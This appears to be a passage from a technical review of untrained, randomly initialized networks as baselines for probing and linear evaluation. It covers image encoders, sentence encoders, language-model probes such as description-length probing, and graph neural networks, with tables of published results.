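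PointNet's design helps explain its near-perfect score. It applies the same small network to each point, then keeps the largest value of each output across all points. When the weights are random, each maximum roughly measures how far the track extends in some combination of position and charge. The researchers had assigned the magnesium labels using each track's length and energy, which are closely related to these maxima. A few handcrafted measurements of length and energy would probably do as well as either network.

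A second task was to tell three-track events from four-track events in boron-10 data. The untrained ResNet scored 52.1%, about the same as the 51.7% from always guessing the most common class, while the untrained PointNet scored 87.2%. After training on oxygen-16 data from a different experiment, the ResNet reached 62.7% and the PointNet 89.9%. The untrained PointNet beat the trained ResNet by more than 24 points, with less than 1% as many weights.

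Wheeler and colleagues compare linear probes on trained and untrained encoders with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In all 16 comparisons, they report a larger gain from the baseline to the untrained encoder than from the untrained encoder to the trained one. They measure these gains in macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, which favours the untrained encoders. With two equally common classes, always giving the same answer has a macro-F1 of about 0.33, while guessing at random has about 0.5. The untrained ResNet's macro-F1 of 0.51 on the boron task therefore counts as a large gain, although its accuracy is at chance. By accuracy, almost all of the ResNet's improvement on that task comes from training, and the gain from the baseline to the untrained encoder is the larger one in 14 of the 16 comparisons.

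### What makes the row high or low

Raw scores are hard to compare across these benchmarks because guessing does much better on some than on others. The last column below gives the untrained network's gain over guessing as a share of the trained network's gain. Guessing means choosing at random on the image datasets and always giving the most common answer on the rest.

| Benchmark and encoder | Source | Guessing | Untrained | Trained | Share |
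|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks | Saxe and colleagues | 10% | 53.2% | 59.5% | 87% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet layer 5 (split-brain) | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | 14.1% | 32.8% | 43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (BYOL) | Grill and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.4% | 74.3% | 2% |
| Atari, mean F1 (ST-DIM) | Anand and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Magnesium-20, PointNet | Wheeler and colleagues | 54.3% | 99.8% | 99.99% | over 99% |
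| Boron-10, PointNet | Wheeler and colleagues | 51.7% | 87.2% | 89.9% | 93% |
| Boron-10, ResNet | Wheeler and colleagues | 51.7% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 3% |

The task explains some of the pattern. An ImageNet classifier must separate 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, in photographs where the object can appear at any size and against any background. Atari screens have fixed backgrounds and a few repeated shapes, so the same value of a variable often produces nearly the same pixels in the same place. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and its images are so small that colour and coarse shape are already informative. Random filters should also work well on textures, as the theory predicts for local features.

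The two boron rows use the same data, labels and type of probe but different architectures, and the untrained network accounts for 93% of the gain in one and 3% in the other. A large training increment can therefore mean that the untrained architecture was a poor fit for the data, and a low score from an untrained network doesn't prove that the task was hard.

The gap between untrained and trained networks also depends on the trained score. Self-supervised training improved so much between 2016 and 2020 that even the untrained AlexNet's 14.1% would be less than a fifth of BYOL's score.

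### Training from scratch is a different baseline

Two well-known studies questioned the value of ImageNet pretraining by comparing it with random initialization. Their random networks were from-scratch baselines, not untrained networks.

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained object detectors on COCO, a set of 118,000 photographs. After 180,000 training steps, a detector that started from ImageNet weights had an average precision of 40.3, and one that started from random weights had 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3 respectively, even though the from-scratch detector had still seen fewer images than the other had in pretraining and fine-tuning combined. The paper reports that the from-scratch detector also catches up when trained on only a tenth of the COCO data.

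*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ImageNet pretraining helps networks classify medical images. Networks were scored by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. On about 200,000 retinal photographs, a ResNet-50 scored 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without it. Much smaller networks came within about one point of these scores and gained almost nothing from pretraining. With only 5,000 images, the ResNet-50's gain from pretraining rose to 2.4 points, while two smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less.

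Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) extended the comparison to pretraining sets of up to 300 million images and networks of up to 380 million weights. According to *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022), that study found that pretraining on natural photographs helps on medical images when both the network and the pretraining set are large.

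These results don't imply that ImageNet training leaves the representation unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that training from scratch takes longer because the network has to learn edges and textures that a pretrained network already has. Both networks can end up with useful features and equal scores, but a frozen random network can't learn those features because its weights are never updated.

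Caron and colleagues ran both comparisons on PASCAL VOC classification, scored by mean average precision. For the "frozen" column, they trained only the three fully connected layers at the top of each network.

| Starting weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random, colour input | 33.2 | 57.0 |
| Random, edge-filtered input | 29.0 | 61.9 |
| Context encoder | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepCluster | 70.4 | 73.7 |
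| ImageNet labels | 78.9 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning raises the random colour network's score by 24 points and that of the network trained on ImageNet labels by only one. It also reverses the ranking of the two random networks. Edge filtering removes information that a frozen random network could have passed on, but it seems to make learning from a small dataset easier.

The "Random init" row in BYOL's transfer table is another baseline trained from scratch, though its name makes it easy to mistake for an untrained network. The right comparison is therefore with the fine-tuned BYOL network, not with a linear classifier on frozen BYOL features. On a dataset of car models, the from-scratch network reached 91.4% accuracy, the fine-tuned network 91.6%, and the linear classifier 67.8%.

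Pretrained weights can also help fine-tuning without supplying any features, so disagreement in the other direction is possible too. Raghu and colleagues found that networks learned much faster from random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones than from ordinary random initialization. They also found that the first layer of a large network changes little during training, even from a random start. After a ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on retinal photographs, its first-layer filters still visibly resembled the random ones it started with.

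### The row in recent papers

By 2020, leading vision papers were already dropping the untrained row. BYOL's main ImageNet tables list other self-supervised methods but omit the random network, whose 1.4% accuracy appears only in the explanation of the method. BYOL reaches 74.3%, so readers hardly need the untrained row to see that most of that accuracy came from training.

Recent papers focus on comparing trained encoders. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tests several kinds of frozen probe with 25 settings each, and where possible compares against other groups' released weights. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* trains four encoders for each condition and five probes on each encoder, then reports confidence intervals across the encoders. Repeated runs estimate the difference between two training methods much better than older tables did,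 but they cannot replace an untrained encoder. It is unclear how many leading vision papers from 2025 and 2026 still report an untrained baseline, perhaps in an appendix.

The untrained row still appears in applied work, where the benefit of training is less obvious. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026), a linear probe for antibiotic activity scored 0.159 on the pretrained encoder and 0.082 on an untrained one, using a measure suited to rare positives. Standard chemical descriptors scored 0.112. The pretrained encoder beat both, but reporting only the untrained row would have overstated the practical gain, because the descriptors were the stronger baseline.

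*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) uses an untrained encoder to find where pretraining helped. At the shallowest of five stages, probes for kidney abnormalities did equally well on the pretrained and random encoders. The pretrained encoder did better at the second stage, and its advantage was largest at the fourth. Even there, its AUC was only 0.605 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.840 after fine-tuning the whole network. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the encoder instead of using it frozen.

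## Untrained sentence encoders and language-model probes

The best-known results about untrained sentence encoders come from controls that keep trained word embeddings and randomize only the layers above them. Such controls test only what training added to how a network combines words.

### Random encoders on trained word vectors

A sentence encoder combines the embeddings of a sentence's words into one vector. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much two well-known encoders gained from training. InferSent learned from labelled sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. SkipThought learned to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence in a collection of books, and its training took about a month.

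Wieting and Kiela compared them with three random encoders. The simplest, a bag of random embedding projections (BOREP), multiplies every word's embedding by the same random matrix, then takes the average or maximum of each coordinate across the words, so it ignores word order. The second, a random LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, as InferSent does. The third is an echo state network, described above.

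All the encoders stayed frozen, and only a logistic regression on top learned the task. The ten tasks came from SentEval, a standard suite whose tasks include predicting the sentiment of a review, the type of a question and the similarity of two sentences. The averages below combine accuracy on eight tasks with correlation, multiplied by 100, on the other two. Scores for the random encoders are means over five draws.

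| Encoder | Numbers per sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word embeddings, no encoder | 300 | 79.9 |
| BOREP | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought (trained) | 4,800 | 82.4 |
| InferSent (trained) | 4,096 | 84.5 |

Wieting and Kiela compared trained encoders with the best random encoder for each task. On average, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher and SkipThought 0.4 points lower. Choosing the best random encoder separately for each task slightly favours the random encoders, and SkipThought was also at a disadvantage because it used older word embeddings. The comparison closest to a random-weight control is between InferSent and the random LSTM, which have the same embeddings, output size and architecture except for the type of pooling. In that comparison, the gain from training is 2.8 points.

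Earlier comparisons often set a trained encoder with thousands of outputs against pooled embeddings with 300, which gave the classifier on the trained encoder many more weights to fit. BOREP removes that advantage and scores 1.9 points higher than the pooled embeddings. The gap between trained and untrained encoders seemed to shrink further when Wieting and Kiela expanded every encoder's output to 24,576 numbers. On classifying question types, the echo state network reached 92.2% and InferSent 90.6%. However, expanding the trained encoders required random projection, which sometimes lowered their scores. InferSent's correlation on one similarity task fell from 88.5 to 79.5. The projection is unlikely to have destroyed information, so the larger classifier was probably harder to fit.

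All these encoders started from pretrained word embeddings, and the random ones used GloVe vectors trained on a large amount of web text. The study therefore measures only the value of training the composition step. When Wieting and Kiela randomized the embeddings as well, the best random encoder lost 5.4 points on average, about three times InferSent's lead over random composition. The loss was largest on sentiment, at around 9 points, and under 1 point on detecting paraphrases. If a word is missing from the classifier's training data, its random vector carries no information about the word's sentiment, but the vectors still match when both sentences of a pair contain the word.

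### Ten probing tasks

SentEval's tasks may require little composition. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for narrower properties of a sentence, each with 100,000 training examples. Across more than 40 sentence embeddings, performance at identifying which word a sentence contains correlated positively with performance on every SentEval task in the comparison. An encoder that preserves the words, as random encoders do, can therefore do well on SentEval.

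Conneau and colleagues also used pretrained embeddings and included untrained versions of three encoders. The table gives percentage accuracy on seven of the tasks. The two LSTMs take the maximum of each number over all positions in the sentence, and the trained one learned to translate English into German.

| Task | Averaged embeddings | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
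| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| Whether one word is out of place | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

Over all ten tasks, the untrained LSTM averages 74.9% and the trained one 76.3%. The difference is small mostly because of the first row, without which it rises from 1.4 to 5.2 points. Training made individual words harder to read out and grammatical structure easier, and these changes partly cancel in the average.

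Architecture again matters a great deal. An untrained convolutional encoder averages 59%, and so does the untrained LSTM if the representation is its final state instead of the maximum over positions. After training on German translation, the convolutional encoder averages about 76%, the same as the trained LSTM that uses the maximum. Training therefore adds about 17 points to the convolutional encoder and about 1 point to that LSTM.

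Conneau and colleagues were puzzled that the untrained LSTM reached 73.3% (last row of the table), because spotting a misplaced word seems to require some knowledge of meaning and averaged embeddings score near the 50% chance level. They suggested that the architecture has useful biases. But when Wieting and Kiela ran the same task, their random LSTM scored 49.7% and InferSent only 53.0%.

A programming detail that Wieting and Kiela found elsewhere may explain the discrepancy. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If the pooling step includes these zeros, the maximum can never be negative, which makes padded sentences distinguishable from unpadded ones. In a dataset of product reviews, 59% of the sentences were padded, and 82% of those were positive reviews. A random LSTM scored 84.0% with the faulty pooling and 78.7% without it. A similar effect could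 have let the probe detect which sentences Conneau and colleagues had altered, although Wieting and Kiela did not test for it on that task. When an untrained network does well on a task for no apparent reason, the data processing may be leaking the labels.

### How much data the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomized the whole network, including the embeddings. They trained LSTMs on several tasks and probed them for each word's part of speech (45 labels) and CCG supertag (1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours). They fitted a probe with one hidden layer on all of the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%, which is a few hundred sentences.

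The table shows accuracy for the untrained LSTM (the mean of two draws), the language model trained on the most data, and a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. For both networks, the accuracy comes from the better of the two LSTM layers.

| Label and probe data | Most frequent label | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
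| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 61.5 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained LSTM is only 3 points behind the trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the baseline that ignores context, while the trained LSTM scores only 2 points lower than it did with all the data. For supertags, the gap between the two LSTMs grows from 8 to 22 points.

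Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their labels, a strategy that requires many examples. To test this, they fitted probes to identify a word a few positions away from the current one. Probes on untrained LSTMs did better than those on any trained LSTM. The trained networks had lost some of the detail useful for memorization but still did better on grammar, so preserving the neighbouring words cannot fully explain their grammar scores.

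The depth of a network can make part of speech easier to read from the first LSTM layer than from the second, even without training. Zhang and Bowman also found this order in untrained LSTMs, at 93.8% and 90.4%. Earlier work had found it in trained translation models, where it looked like a learned division of labour.

### Description length

Training the probe on less data exposes the difference between trained and untrained networks, but researchers have to choose how much less. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced that choice with a score that covers the whole learning curve. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits,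 which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when *p* is 0.99.

At the start Bob has no probe. Alice therefore sends a small first block of *t*₁ labels without one, at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then fit the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue in this way through *S* blocks:

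description length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − [log₂ *p*₁(block 2) + log₂ *p*₂(block 3) + … + log₂ *p*_(*S*−1)(block *S*)]

Here *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1) is the probability that a probe fitted on the first *i* blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one. If the probe learns quickly, the early blocks take few bits to encode and the total code is short. Voita and Titov also tested a second version, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

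They applied the method to ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang also used. Their control kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. The table compares the embeddings alone with the random and trained versions of the first layer above them. Description length is in thousands of bits, and lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy: embeddings / random / trained | Description length: embeddings / random / trained |
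|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

On parts of speech, the random layer is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one but needs 53% more bits. The difference also shows in accuracy, since the random layer makes almost twice as many errors, but it is easy to overlook when accuracy is near 100%. Description length adds more information on semantic roles, where the random layer closes 31% of the accuracy gap between the embeddings and the trained layer but only 9% of the gap in bits. On the last task, the random layer improves accuracy slightly but needs more bits than the embeddings alone, although the second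 version of the code gives a different result here.

By this measure, the random layer is still useful for parts of speech and grammatical relations. Relative to the embeddings, it saves over 60% as many bits as the trained layer does. Mixing in the neighbouring words helps with these tasks even when the mixing is random.

Accuracy did not show that Hewitt and Liang's random word labels were harder to learn than real parts of speech. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on the real parts of speech. Description length showed the difference clearly, at 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the parts of speech. It also always ranked ELMo's two upper layers in the same order, while their order by accuracy could change with the probe's random seed.

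### A hundred random copies, and a map of the world

The studies so far used at most a few draws of random weights, too few to show how much untrained scores vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts with a single randomly initialized copy of BERT, an early transformer language model. In a test on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on this copy predicted sentiment better than chance. An appendix reports three experiments that each compare a trained model with 100 random draws.

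The trained BERT was distinguishable from the random copies only in its middle layers for parts of speech, and in no layer for sentiment. The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A probe on the embeddings reached an *R*² of about 0.45, and one on activations that had passed through random transformer blocks still reached about 0.38. By the last layers, the trained model scored clearly higher than the random copies. Training therefore improved the predictions, but reporting only the trained score would have made it look as if the model's layers were responsible for accuracy that the embeddings already provided.

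The third experiment is relevant to a well-known claim about world models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models at the last token of a name, to predict where a place is, or when a person lived or a work appeared. They took the probes' high *R*² as evidence that the models represent space and time.

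*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined these scores with a raw-input baseline that uses only the spelling of the names. A name ending in "-ville" or "-grad", for example, narrows down the region. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw *R*², but the probes still recovered 63–77% of the variation that spelling left unexplained. If spelling alone gave an *R*² of 0.5 and the probe 0.85, for instance, spelling would account for 59% of the probe's score, and the probe would recover 70% of the remaining variation. These results support a weaker form of the claim.

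It does less well for New York City, where the published *R*² for the 7-billion-weight model was only 0.219. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that scores this low cannot distinguish a map of the city from clues in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test supports this, since probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the fitting. An untrained copy of Llama-2 could also do better or worse than the study's spelling features.

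### What a high random score leaves open

A tie with a random copy does not show that the trained model lacks the information, so BERT may well encode sentiment. This is true even when the untrained network scores much higher. Conneau and colleagues trained an LSTM as an autoencoder, which has to reproduce a sentence from its vector, so the vector must preserve most of the words. Yet a probe for word content scored 17.5% on this encoder and 88.8% on the untrained one. The trained encoder probably stored the words in a form that a simple probe could not read.

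If a trained and an untrained network tie on a probe, that probe doesn't support the claim about training, but the two networks may do well for different reasons. When Zhang and Bowman used all their labelled data, an autoencoder did slightly worse than an untrained LSTM on parts of speech, at 93.1% against 93.8%. With 1% of the data, the same autoencoder led by about 8 points. Refitting the probe on less data is an easy next step after a tie and can reveal a difference that doesn't show up with the full dataset.

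### Controls in recent studies of large language models

Recent probing studies often include a randomized control, but usually not an untrained network. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way probe on 13 language models. Average accuracy fell to 0.332, from between 0.69 and 0.91 with true labels. This shows that the probes were not fitting arbitrary classes, but an untrained model might also have scored well above a third with true labels.

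Other studies replace the representations with noise. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses random vectors with the same size and variance as BERT's, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) fits concept probes for seven language models on random embeddings or random labels. Vectors unrelated to the text are a much weaker baseline than an untrained network, and almost any encoder should outperform them.

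A random projection of a trained model's activations can preserve what the model learned, so a high probe score on the projection would not be evidence against the role of training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random matrix to compress each activation to 64 numbers, repeats the probe, and rightly calls this a compression comparison. Its third control, a probe on short character sequences from the text, is closer to what an untrained network tests.

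*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features in individual dimensions of a model's activations and, as an untrained control, repeats the search on randomly initialized copies of three models. It scores features by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and counts those that reach 0.75.

| Model | Untrained score | Trained score | Untrained features at 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
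| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The trained models clearly outperform their untrained copies, which supports the claim that the features depend on training. Still, the untrained copies achieve 36% to 52% of the trained models' advantage over chance. The study attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers, and suggests that the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. It used one random seed per model, so the differences between the three untrained scores may partly be due to the choice of seed.

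Comparable controls are hard to find in probing studies from 2025 and 2026 that claim to detect truth, deception or a world model in a large language model. They would be useful because the true and false statements in a dataset can differ in wording as well as in truth. A random network would pass those wording differences on to the probe, much as it passes on the clues in place names.

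## Untrained graph networks and random node features

Graph neural networks (GNNs) often score well before training because part of what they compute doesn't depend on their weights. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and a GNN updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The edges determine which nodes' features are combined, whether the weights are trained or random.

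### Message passing and the Weisfeiler–Lehman test

A GNN works in rounds of message passing. In each round, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors, combines the total with its own vector and puts the result through a small network. In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common design, node *v* receives the new vector

*h*ᵥ′ = MLP[(1 + ε) *h*ᵥ + sum of *h*ᵤ over all neighbours *u* of *v*]

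where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and ε is a single number. After a few rounds, the GNN pools the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, usually by adding or averaging them.

The 1968 Weisfeiler–Lehman (WL) test follows the same steps with colours instead of vectors. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes keep the same colour only if they already shared one and their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. If two graphs end up with different counts of any colour, they have different structures.

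After one round of the WL test, a three-node path has two colours, because its ends have one neighbour each and its middle node has two. A triangle has only one colour, so the test distinguishes the two graphs. An untrained GNN can also distinguish them with a single ReLU unit. In the example below, ε is 0, every node starts at 1, and the unit's random weight is 0.7.

| | Path: each end | Path: middle | Path: sum | Triangle: each node | Triangle: sum |
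|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 4.9 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Round 2 | 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45 | 0.7 × 4.9 = 3.43 | 8.33 | 0.7 × 6.3 = 4.41 | 13.23 |

Any positive weight would separate the two graphs. A negative weight would give zero for both, but a network with many units almost always has some positive weights.

Adding matters here because if each node instead averaged its own value with its neighbours', every average would be 1, and both graphs would have a sum of 2.1 after the first round. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), which introduced GIN, showed that sums can distinguish some collections of neighbours that averages cannot.

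The WL test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour. In the untrained GNN above, every node has the value 2.1 after one round, and both graphs have a sum of 12.6. Training cannot help, because no message-passing GNN can separate graphs that the WL test cannot, as *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains. If a label depends on such a difference, trained and untrained GNNs will score the same because neither can detect it.

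This limit probably has little effect on most published comparisons. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) notes that the WL test can distinguish most graphs in the common benchmark datasets.

### From telling graphs apart to classifying them

A good classifier also needs similar graphs to have similar vectors. *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) defines a distance between graphs based on a continuous version of the WL test, and proves that two graphs are close in this distance if and only if all message-passing GNNs up to a certain depth and steepness give them similar outputs. A large enough collection of random GNNs should therefore roughly preserve the distance, and a very wide untrained GNN acts as such a collection.

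Böker and colleagues tested this on six small datasets with two architectures, GIN and GraphConv, each with three layers of 512 units. They trained one copy of each network in full and only the output layers of a second copy. The second copy was more accurate in six of the twelve comparisons. Full training helped most on a set of Reddit discussions, where it raised GIN's accuracy from 82.3% to 89.7% and GraphConv's from 77.2% to 82.4%.

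Some untrained networks won mainly because the trained network did poorly. On IMDB-BINARY, a set of 1,000 graphs of actors who appeared together, the untrained GraphConv reached 65.8% and the trained one 59.1%. The fully trained GraphConv probably overfitted or trained badly, since both versions of GIN reached about 70%.

### Early demonstrations and baselines

A classic demonstration uses Wayne Zachary's record of the social ties among 34 members of a karate club. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a GNN that takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours. A three-layer GCN with random weights maps each member to a point on a plane, and in the published plot the points form groups resembling the club's four communities. The result looks comparable to that of DeepWalk, which requires training.

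The plot is weaker evidence than it seems. An algorithm had found the four communities from the social ties, and repeated averaging pulls connected members together whatever the weights are. The plot also shows only one representative example, with no score.

*Deep Graph Infomax* (DGI, 2018) trains a GNN without labels to distinguish the real graph from a corrupted one, for example one with node features shuffled between nodes. It then fits a linear classifier on the frozen node vectors. The table gives DGI's reported scores for this classifier on the trained encoder's vectors, on an untrained encoder's vectors, and on the raw node features. The first three datasets are citation networks, where the task is to predict each paper's topic and the score is accuracy. The other two use F1 (multiplied by 100 here), and the tasks are to predict the community of a Reddit post and the roles of a protein.

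| Dataset | Labelled training nodes | Raw features | Untrained | Trained (DGI) | Training increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 47.9 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 13.0 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 49.3 | 61.9 | 71.8 | 9.9 |
| Pubmed | 60 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 7.2 |
| Reddit | 151,708 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 0.7 |
| Protein roles | 44,906 | 42.2 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 1.2 |

On the last two datasets, the untrained encoder beat all four trained versions of GraphSAGE, an earlier unsupervised method whose best scores were 90.8 and 50.2. Without the untrained baseline, readers might have attributed DGI's lead over GraphSAGE to training, when it came mostly from the architecture. The small gains from training are still larger than the variation across 50 runs, which was 0.1 to 0.2 points.

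The gain from training is much larger where labels are scarce. This fits the results for sentence encoders, where fitting the probe on less data widened the gap between trained and untrained networks. But the datasets with many labels also had deeper encoders and different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of label count. A high untrained score can still leave room for improvement, as on protein roles, where a fully supervised GNN reached 96.9.

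For whole graphs, *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines* (Luzhnica, Day and Lio, 2019) compared a one-layer GCN with fixed random weights, the same GCN with trained weights, and a network that ignores the edges and receives only the pooled node features. Each passed its output to a trained multi-layer classifier rather than a linear probe. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dataset | Ignores edges | Random GCN | Trained GCN |
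|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins) | 80.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| PROTEINS | 75.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| COLLAB (scientific collaborations) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Reddit | 41.0 | 36.2 | 45.0 |

On the two protein datasets, the random GCN and the network without access to the edges both tie with the trained GCN. A classifier therefore hardly needs the graph structure to reach these scores, so the random GCN's result doesn't show that random message passing captures the important structure. On Reddit, where training the GCN adds 8.8 points, the random layer does worse than no layer.

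Luzhnica and colleagues also found that deeper GNNs can contain layers that training barely changes. With standard initialization, almost no learning signal reached the later layers, and shortcut connections let the classifier use the early ones instead. A deep trained GNN's score may therefore come from its early layers.

### Contrastive learning and dataset size

In *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines* (2025), Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues review earlier calls for better controls and say that few papers have followed them. Errica and colleagues argued in 2020 for fixed data splits, repeated runs and simple baselines in graph classification. In 2022, Trivedi and colleagues recommended untrained baselines for contrastive learning, and a second paper by Trivedi's group found that contrastive methods performed only marginally better than untrained encoders on standard benchmarks.

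Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs different ones. GraphCL, a widely used method, makes two altered copies of each graph by randomly deleting nodes or edges. If *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ are the vectors for the two copies of graph *n*, its loss is

ℓₙ = −log { exp[sim(*a*ₙ, *b*ₙ)/τ] / Σ exp[sim(*a*ₙ, *b*ₘ)/τ] }

where the sum runs over the other graphs *m* in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the two copies of a graph become more alike or when different graphs become less alike.

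Khanna and colleagues tested GraphCL and three other methods. JOAO chooses the graph alterations automatically, SimGRACE adds noise to the encoder's weights instead of altering the graph, and InfoGraph matches parts of a graph with the whole. The encoder was a three-layer GIN with 32 units per layer and sum pooling. They froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its output.

One control was the same GIN with random weights. Another was a list of handcrafted statistics: the number of nodes, the average number of neighbours and a five-bin histogram of neighbour counts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The contrastive column shows the range over the four methods and a second version of JOAO.

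| Dataset | Graphs | Contrastive methods | Untrained GIN | Handcrafted statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 86.8–89.0 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 74.1–75.4 | 74.6 | 73.8 |
| DD | 1,178 | 72.9–78.6 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 76.2–79.1 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 70.2–73.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 82.5–89.5 | 76.9 | 87.7 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 69.3–71.7 | 62.9 | 69.5 |

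The untrained GIN and the statistics each fall within the contrastive range on three datasets. Both controls are clearly behind the contrastive methods only on NCI1, a set of molecules. Even there, a method that predates GNNs and compares graphs by their WL colours reached 80.0%, more than any of the contrastive methods.

Khanna and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using OGBG-MOLHIV, a set of 41,127 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. They trained GraphCL and fitted the probe on the same subset, which ranged from 1% to 100% of the training molecules. The score was ROC-AUC on a fixed test set, averaged over five runs. With up to about 4,000 molecules, the untrained encoder and the handcrafted statistics matched or beat GraphCL. Above about 4,500, GraphCL moved ahead of both, but its lead levelled off at around 2 points, even with all 33,000.

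The crossover doesn't establish that contrastive learning needs 4,000 graphs. A larger subset gave GraphCL more graphs to learn from and the probe more labels, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Every run also made 100 passes through its subset in batches of 256, which works out to about 1,600 weight updates for GraphCL with 4,000 molecules and nearly 13,000 with the full set. Its weakness on small subsets may come partly from too little training. Chemists often have many molecules and few labels, so a more relevant test for them would train on all the molecules and vary only the number of labels.

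The 2-point plateau is also specific to one method, one task and a small encoder. Khanna and colleagues ran a further test on artificial graphs, each with one of six small patterns attached to a random tree. Only the pattern determined the class, and a larger tree made the task harder.

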